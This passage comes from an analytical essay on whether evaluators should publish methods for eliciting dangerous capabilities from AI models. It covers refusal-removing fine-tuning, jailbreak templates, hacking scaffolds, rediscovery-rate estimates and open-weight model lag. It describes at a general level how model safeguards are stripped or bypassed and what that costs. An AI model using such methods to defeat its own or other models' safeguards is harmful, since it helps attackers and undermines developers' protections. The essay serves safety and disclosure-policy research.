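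Companies do not have to sign the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act, the European law behind it. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall were not due to begin until a year later.

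Disclosure to a regulator and attestation serve different readers. The AI Office can question a company's elicitation and use these powers to take action. Independent scientists and people in other countries learn nothing from a confidential submission unless the office publishes its opinion. A short public statement from the office on each submission would give them some of the benefits of attestation without revealing the methods.

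### How much companies reported in 2025

In the most direct check so far, none of the three company reports examined met STREAM's criterion on elicitation techniques. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, graded the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these spring 2025 reports partly for being among the most detailed available.

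The reports seem to have missed even the minimum. At least one report partly satisfied each of 16 criteria, out of the 23 that the researchers compared. No report satisfied any of the other seven, which included the criterion on elicitation techniques. Reed and colleagues note that many model reports do give some basic information about elicitation. However, a company must cover every item on the list to reach the minimum. A company that describes its prompts and tools can still earn no points if it leaves out how it generated answers.

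All three graders had helped write STREAM, and they admit that the grading required some subjective judgement. To limit this, two of them usually graded each test separately before all three discussed the results, and they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The reports came out before STREAM did, so the grades show how closely existing practice matched the standard, not whether companies ignored it.

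Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may have withheld some details to avoid helping attackers or because the details were commercially valuable. These are plausible reasons for not describing a training dataset, but much less convincing reasons for omitting the simpler items in the minimum, such as whether the model had web search or how many attempts it made. Those details would hardly help an attacker. OpenAI's o3 report acknowledges that evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities", and readers need these facts to estimate how far above that bound the model might be.

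The companies could also have earned credit by having an outside body vouch for sensitive details they withheld. The graders accepted such attestations where companies provided them, but no report met the elicitation criterion this way either.

There is less evidence on later models. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison covered newer systems, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that only three of eight developers reported any elicitation. OpenAI did not say which techniques it used in which tests, although STREAM's main text requires a list of techniques for each test. The comparison also found that at least one developer had varied how much computing it used in its chemical and biological tests, for example by reporting results for five attempts.

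A broader project, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), found systematic gaps in how results were reported for 5,816 models on 635 tests. Most of the tests did not measure dangerous capabilities, which suggests that poor reporting is common across the field and not just a precaution against biological misuse. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed, but neither their grades nor the Future of Life Institute's comparison covers a model released in 2026.

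## Are the methods generic, and how soon would others find them?

Evaluators who publish an elicitation method often say that it is not new and that others would soon find it. The six cases allow a rough check of this claim, because several authors withheld something that outsiders then produced themselves. The table lists one main work per case, except in the last row, which covers the three company reports that Reed and colleagues graded.

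| Case | Year | Ingredient | Level disclosed | Withheld | Skill and money needed | Known rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues, Llama 2 | 2023 | Refusal removal | Cost and conditions | Exact methods, training data, weights | Experience of training models; less than $200 per model | Another team's full procedure was already public |
| Dombrowski and colleagues, safety gap toolkit | 2025 | Refusal removal | Artifact (code) | Answers to the dangerous questions | Some programming; a few dollars for a 70-billion-parameter model | Nothing left to rediscover |
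| Wallace and colleagues, gpt-oss | 2025 | Refusal removal, fine-tuning, web browsing | Kind of method, with parts of a recipe | Private data, altered weights, actual cost | A specialist team; an assumed budget of at least $1 million | Refusal removal on the smaller model within two weeks; none known for the biology training |
| Kinniment and colleagues, ARC Evals agents | 2023 | Scaffold | Kind of method, with full tasks | Code, full transcripts, account of weaknesses | One programmer with a laptop | A similar agent soon afterwards |
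| Fang and colleagues, hacking agent | 2024 | Scaffold and prompt | Most of a recipe | Prompt, code, model outputs | 91 lines of code; $8.80 per success | No direct copy known; ordinary coding agents did harder work by 2026 |
| Company reports on chemical and biological tests | 2025 | Prompts, scaffolds, fine-tuning | Less than STREAM's minimum | Many details of elicitation | Not reported | Outsiders cannot tell |

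When the missing piece was ordinary programming or a common training method, somebody supplied it quickly or had already published it. The clearest exception is OpenAI's specialist biology training, which no outside team is known to have matched in the 14 months since August 2025. But the company reports disclose so little that an outside team might already be using the same elicitation methods as one of the companies without anyone being able to tell.

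### "Generic" and "soon found" are separate claims

A method is generic if it relies on common tools and works on many models. Whether others would soon find it depends on how many people are looking, what resources they have and whether they would notice that it worked. Chain-of-thought prompting is extremely generic, but it did not spread at first, even by Christiano's account, in which several people thought of it within two months. A phrase that gets past one company's filter may work on nothing else, but users could find it within days if enough of them are trying.

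The word "generic" also has two meanings that support opposite decisions. It can mean that a method is commonplace, in which case publishing it adds little, or that it works on almost any model, in which case publishing it adds more because readers can use it on models that don't exist yet. FAR.AI's removal code is generic in both ways, so calling it generic does not settle whether to release it. A method can also be only partly generic. Fine-tuning gpt-oss on biology was a standard idea, but the private data used for it was hard to replace.

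Two research teams with papers from 2026 held similar beliefs about their prompts but made opposite decisions about publishing them. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested whether language models could find known security flaws in old versions of plugins for WordPress, a program for running websites. The researchers plan to publish their prompts, which they describe as unsophisticated and made up of well-known structures and keywords. They think the prompts will help developers more than attackers. This judgement is reasonable for simple prompts tested on flaws the team assumed developers had already fixed.

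*ADVERSA* (2026) studied how well the safeguards of hosted models hold up over several turns of conversation. It describes the successful approaches as general categories already documented in the literature but withholds the exact wording, on the grounds that a precise template could help attackers more than it would help research. Other researchers can request the full material.

This distinguishes a familiar idea from a working version of it, a difference the word "generic" tends to obscure. But the paper also says that no company received a warning before publication, because the approaches were widely known and the study had found no new technical flaw. If the exact wording was useful enough to keep from attackers, it would probably also have helped Anthropic, Google and OpenAI test their filters, and sending it to them privately would have taken almost no effort.

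An author can also decide what to withhold without estimating how soon others would rediscover it. *Whetstones* (2026) pitted an adaptive malware program against software that detects malware by its behaviour. The researchers released the whole defensive side but described the malware only in outline, because it was "a deployable capability". This approach works well when attack and defence are separate programs, but it is harder to apply to elicitation, where the scaffold that tests a model may also be the one an attacker would use.

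### A simple model of rediscovery

As an illustration, suppose that other people find a withheld method at a steady average rate of *r* times a year, and that whoever finds it first publishes it. Withholding the method then delays its publication by 1/*r* years on average, or six months if *r* is 2. The chance that nobody has found it after *t* years is e<sup>−*rt*</sup>, which shrinks quickly when *r* is large.

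Publication dates give a rough rate at which teams found ways to remove refusals in the autumn of 2023. In the four and a half months from Meta's release of Llama 2 in July to the end of November, three teams outside Palisade published closely related results, two on Llama 2 and one on GPT-4. That is a rate of about 8 a year, or an average delay of six and a half weeks. Leaving out the GPT-4 team gives a rate of about 5 a year and a delay of nearly ten weeks. Palisade actually gained less time than this, because one full procedure came out before its own paper.

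No such count exists for a method that needs private data and a seven-figure budget, so any rate is a guess. Suppose 20 organisations have the specialists, the data and the money, and each has a 1% chance per year of doing the work and publishing it. The rate is then 0.2 publications a year, and the average delay is five years. If each has a 5% chance, the average delay falls to one year.

| Method | Finds per year (*r*) | Average delay | Chance that nobody has found it after six months |
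|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal removal, autumn 2023 | 5 to 8 | 6 to 10 weeks | 2% to 7% |
| Private data and a seven-figure budget, 5% chance per organisation | 1 | 1 year | 61% |
| The same, 1% chance per organisation | 0.2 | 5 years | 90% |

In the 14 months since OpenAI's study, no match for the expensive method is known to have appeared. If others found such methods twice a year on average, the chance of seeing none in that time would be about 10%. At once a year it would be 31%, and at once every five years it would be 79%. The lack of a known match is therefore some evidence against very fast rediscovery, but it is too weak to distinguish a delay of one year from one of five.

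### Why the visible cases mislead

The model's worst flaw is that the data people would use to set the rate cover only rediscovered methods. When a team withholds a method and nobody else finds it, there is usually no second paper to show how long the secrecy lasted.

Suppose there are ten withheld methods. Five are easy to find and stay secret for two months each on average, while the other five are hard to find and stay secret for ten years each on average. After a year, almost all of the easy methods will be public, along with perhaps one of the hard ones. Someone who looked only at the public methods would conclude that secrecy usually lasts about two months, but the average for all ten is about five years.

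Rediscovery can also happen sooner than the public record suggests. A criminal who finds a method has no reason to publish it, so the first find may come long before the first publication. But if the criminal keeps the method private, researchers who withhold it still protect against other attackers. The model leaves out this protection because it is based on the assumption that every find becomes public.

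Able researchers are also not typical attackers. The people who removed refusals in 2023 trained language models as part of their work. Jack Morris, who removed them from gpt-oss-20b in 2025, also had skills and contacts that most attackers lack. How quickly such people find a method is a good guide to how soon another research team will publish it, but a poor one to how soon a fraudster could work it out alone. Coding agents probably reduce this difference, since they can do some of the programming an attacker would otherwise have to learn.

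The rate also depends on what the author discloses. OpenAI's summary of ARC Evals' early tests inspired the creator of Auto-GPT, even though it gave no instructions. If an author announces that a method worked, says what kind of method it was and reports that it was cheap, more people are likely to look for it. An estimate of *r* made before anyone knew the goal was achievable would therefore be too low, and withholding the remaining details would gain the author less time than expected.

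Finally, similar results that appear close together may not be independent. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a competition to solve abstract puzzles, calls the "refinement loop" the defining theme of that year. In such a loop, a program repeatedly uses feedback to improve its attempt at a task. Several kinds of system used one, including very small networks and programs built around commercial models. This harmless example suggests how fast an idea for a scaffold can appear across a field. But entrants could read each other's published work, so some of the apparent rediscovery was probably copying. The same is true of refusal removal, where Lermen and colleagues cite the earlier procedure by Yang and colleagues.

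### Who can use a published method

Even a better estimate of the rate would not show who benefits when a method becomes public. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe offer a framework for answering that in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019). Its questions about attackers are whether they would have had the knowledge anyway and whether they can absorb and use it.

On these two tests, publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the research but could not have produced it themselves. A government hacking team may gain almost nothing from a recipe for removing a model's refusals, because it could write its own. Someone who has never trained a model may also gain nothing, because they could not use it.

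Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a certain model. Ten could work out the method themselves, 90 could follow a good recipe, and 900 could do neither. Publishing the recipe raises the number of capable attackers from 10 to 100, and publishing a finished artifact raises it to nearly 1,000. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the strength of the argument that "others would find it anyway" differs between the five levels of disclosure. Rediscovery by ten experts would be a weak excuse for releasing something that anyone could run, because the release would mainly help the 900 who could neither find the method nor follow a recipe.

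Shevlane and Dafoe ask similar questions about defenders, and also whether a good defence exists at all. They point out that AI researchers borrowed many of their ideas about openness from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often helps defenders because the software company can fix it. They argue that disclosure may not help defenders in AI research. Refusal removal on downloaded weights has no fix, and neither does a phishing method that exploits people's trust.

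Defenders may also need less detail than attackers. A developer deciding whether to release weights needs to know that fine-tuning defeats refusals, and at roughly what cost. It can then run its own test. An attacker who wants the altered model needs the procedure. In that situation, the first three levels of disclosure provide much of the benefit, and the last two add most of the danger. The main exception is small research groups that cannot build their own test.

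Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that someone else will publish. If every author publishes because they expect others to, the prediction comes true even if all of them would have preferred to wait. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest asking what rule the whole field should follow.

A field-wide rule to withhold methods is fragile because a single team can undermine it by publishing. If four teams find the same method and each independently has an 80% chance of withholding it, there is only a 41% chance that all four will. In 2023, one team published everything, which undid much of what Palisade's caution might have achieved. The rule therefore works best for methods that only a few teams can produce. Secrecy also delays the spread of those methods the longest.

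It also matters whether someone else has already published the method or is only expected to. Readers can check whether it is already public, but a prediction that it soon will be usually comes from someone who would like to publish. An author who can point to an equally complete public procedure has a good case that another description adds little, but a more convenient tool might still add more.

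### The argument against obscurity

Another common defence of publication is that secrecy does not work as protection. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) write in the ethics statement of *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that withholding their findings would be "security through obscurity", which does not stop adversaries from identifying failures.

The phrase "security by obscurity" comes from computer security, where it means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. Experts have long opposed this. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs advised that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy stole its design. Their view rested mostly on experience until Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, built what they describe as the first rigorous model of it.

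In their model, hackers choose which of several systems to examine for flaws. Good hackers report what they find so that someone can fix it, and bad hackers exploit or sell it. An open system costs nothing to examine and a closed one costs something. If several hackers examine the same system, each has a chance of being first that depends on skill:

*p<sub>i</sub>* = *w*(*s<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ*<sub>j</sub>* *w*(*s<sub>j</sub>*)

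Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is the skill of hacker *i*, *w* turns skill into a weight, and the sum covers everyone examining that system. Two equally skilled hackers therefore each have a 50% chance. Good and bad hackers have the same range of skill, but bad hackers tend to gain more from a find.

In an invented example, examining the closed system costs 3, and a find is worth 4 to the good hacker and 10 to the bad one. The good hacker can expect at least 2 from the open system (half of 4, if the bad hacker examines it too) and at most 1 from the closed one (4 minus 3), so the good hacker chooses the open system whatever the bad one does. The bad hacker can then expect 5 from sharing the open system or 7 from having the closed one alone, and chooses the closed one. The cost of examining the closed system therefore deters the good hacker, who would have reported its flaws, but not the bad one.

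Park and Park prove that a similar result holds for many hackers and many systems. If there are enough hackers, someone who will exploit the flaw is more likely to find it first in a closed system than in an open one. That number need not be large. If an average of five hackers examine a system, the chance that nobody examines it is below 1%.

This is useful support for letting outsiders test AI models, but it does not justify publishing a working attack. The analysis compares systems that are easier or harder to examine. It does not cover what a hacker should publish after finding a flaw, and it has good hackers improving security only because someone can fix the flaws they report. An open-weight model is already completely open to examination, people already know that its refusals can be removed, and no fix will reach the copies that people have downloaded. Kerckhoffs's advice also depends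 on the owner being able to change part of the system. An army whose cipher design becomes public can keep using it with new secret keys, but a developer has nothing similar to change in a model on someone else's computer.

Kaunismaa and colleagues were more cautious in practice than the slogan. They told the model developers about their results before publication and left out details they considered dangerous. Their argument is a convincing reason to disclose that a safeguard fails, because a developer or government that trusted the safeguard would otherwise make bad decisions. It is a much less convincing reason to disclose everything, and their omissions suggest that they agree.

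### When the knowledge is missing from the model

So far, others have rediscovered these methods quickly, mainly because removing refusals only has to expose knowledge already in the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that well-known techniques that need few resources defeated even newer refusal-based safeguards. They suggest that robust safety will require removing the harmful knowledge itself.

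In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep such knowledge out of models by filtering the training text. Before training, they used a list of keywords to flag documents that might concern biological threats. The stricter version of the filter dropped every flagged document, removing more than 8% of the main training text. In the milder version, a second program checked flagged documents during the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and compared them with one trained on the unfiltered text.

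The filtered models knew much less about the biology that the researchers used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. It was also hard to teach them the missing material, even with 10,000 steps of training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of related text, enough to fill roughly 2,000 long books. Earlier safeguards had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

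If filtering works on larger models, the argument that the methods are generic becomes weaker. Anyone can remove refusals from a filtered model with a public tool, but this does not supply the knowledge left out of its training. An attacker also has to find suitable text and train the model on a lot of it, which takes knowledge of the subject and some computing power. Others would then rediscover the whole process at a rate closer to that for OpenAI's biology training than to that for the 2023 experiments. A published description of which data restores the ability would also help an attacker more, so evaluators who test filtered models would have a stronger reason to withhold it.

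The evidence has important limits. O'Brien and colleagues used small models and did not try to make them competitive with others of their size. They also found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example through a search tool. None of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents. Filtering seems better suited to biology than to hacking, because much of what a model needs to attack software is ordinary programming knowledge that developers want to keep.

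### How much a scaffold can still add

If a filtered model can look up the information it lacks, the scaffold that lets it do so becomes more important. In recent hacking tests, Claude Mythos Preview did far better than other models with the same coding agent, which suggests that scaffolds matter less than they used to. But the comparison kept the scaffold nearly constant, so it doesn't show how much a better one would have added.

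A harmless test from September 2026 shows that the effect can still be very large. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model reached a top score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

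The two top scores came from different levels of reasoning effort, but Astra also scored much higher with the adapter when effort was equal. At the highest level, it scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. At the low level, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. The adapter was also cheaper at every level. The two top scores cost about $26,000 with the Standard harness and $19,000 with the adapter.

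An outsider needed little skill to find this improvement, because OpenAI had already described it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, about five weeks before the Astra result, reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did far better when the harness retained its reasoning and condensed its conversations. But OpenAI's researchers wrote that Sol's low scores had puzzled them at first. Features that are easy to use and available to customers can therefore produce a large gain that isn't obvious even to people who know the model well. This suggests that simple scaffolds are not always rediscovered quickly.

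ARC Prize had a good reason to use the plainer harness, since it wanted to compare companies fairly. It now publishes both scores, with the conditions labeled. Without that label, the scores can badly mislead readers. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison measured Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its launch coverage. Naming the type of harness would have prevented it, and doing so for a dangerous capability would usually help an attacker very little.

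Puzzle games may exaggerate how much a scaffold adds to an attack. They reward remembering what happened many moves ago, and ARC Prize notes that their rules are fixed and goals closed-ended. A real network changes, and its owners may be watching. But hacking agents also have to keep track of long tasks, and Incalmo showed in 2025 how far conventional software could make up for a model's weaknesses there.

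Some attackers build their own scaffolds without waiting for researchers to publish one. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had built one around Claude Code and used it against roughly 30 organisations. Keeping evaluators' scaffolds private would not have stopped such a group, but its success is weak evidence about what less capable criminals could build.

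### When open-weight models catch up

Restricting access to the best hosted models limits what attackers can do with a published scaffold only until an open-weight model is as capable. The danger of early publication therefore depends partly on how long that takes.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity. The institute tested models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. On the short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On the simulated attacks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The institute considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. Its earlier tests of open-weight models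 from January to September 2025 found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. Under the rediscovery model, the chance that a method is still unpublished after a lag of 4 to 7 months is between about 1% and 17% at the 2023 rates for refusal removal, and about 90% at 0.2 finds a year. By the time an open-weight model catches up, others will probably have published a withheld method that takes few resources to develop, but probably not one that takes many.

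The lag also complicates plans to publish after a fixed time, such as the 12 months that the Frontier Model Forum suggests. A hacking scaffold published on that schedule could come out several months after an open-weight model had become good enough to run it without monitoring. Publishing at once would let defenders use the scaffold for the whole preparation time, but attackers could save a copy for later. A private release to defenders would reduce this problem but leave out people nobody had thought to include.

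The estimated lag of 4 to 7 months is not fixed, and it may be longer for the hardest attacks than for the tasks that AISI used in July. AISI warns that its result does not predict when open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports later tests in which the open-weight Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking.

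The figure also applies only to hacking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses outside data to estimate that open models generally trail closed ones by four to eight months, but this does not show how long they would take to catch up on dangerous biology. Filtering could lengthen the delay in biology if developers adopted it.

Price matters once an open-weight model is good enough. AISI calculated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far in the attack, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts can partly replace a better method, as in Fang and colleagues' experiments.

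AISI made no special effort at elicitation in these tests and thinks the results slightly underestimate what open-weight models can do. Better elicitation could bring those models closer to the closed ones without any new model release, and a published method that achieved this would leave defenders less time to prepare.
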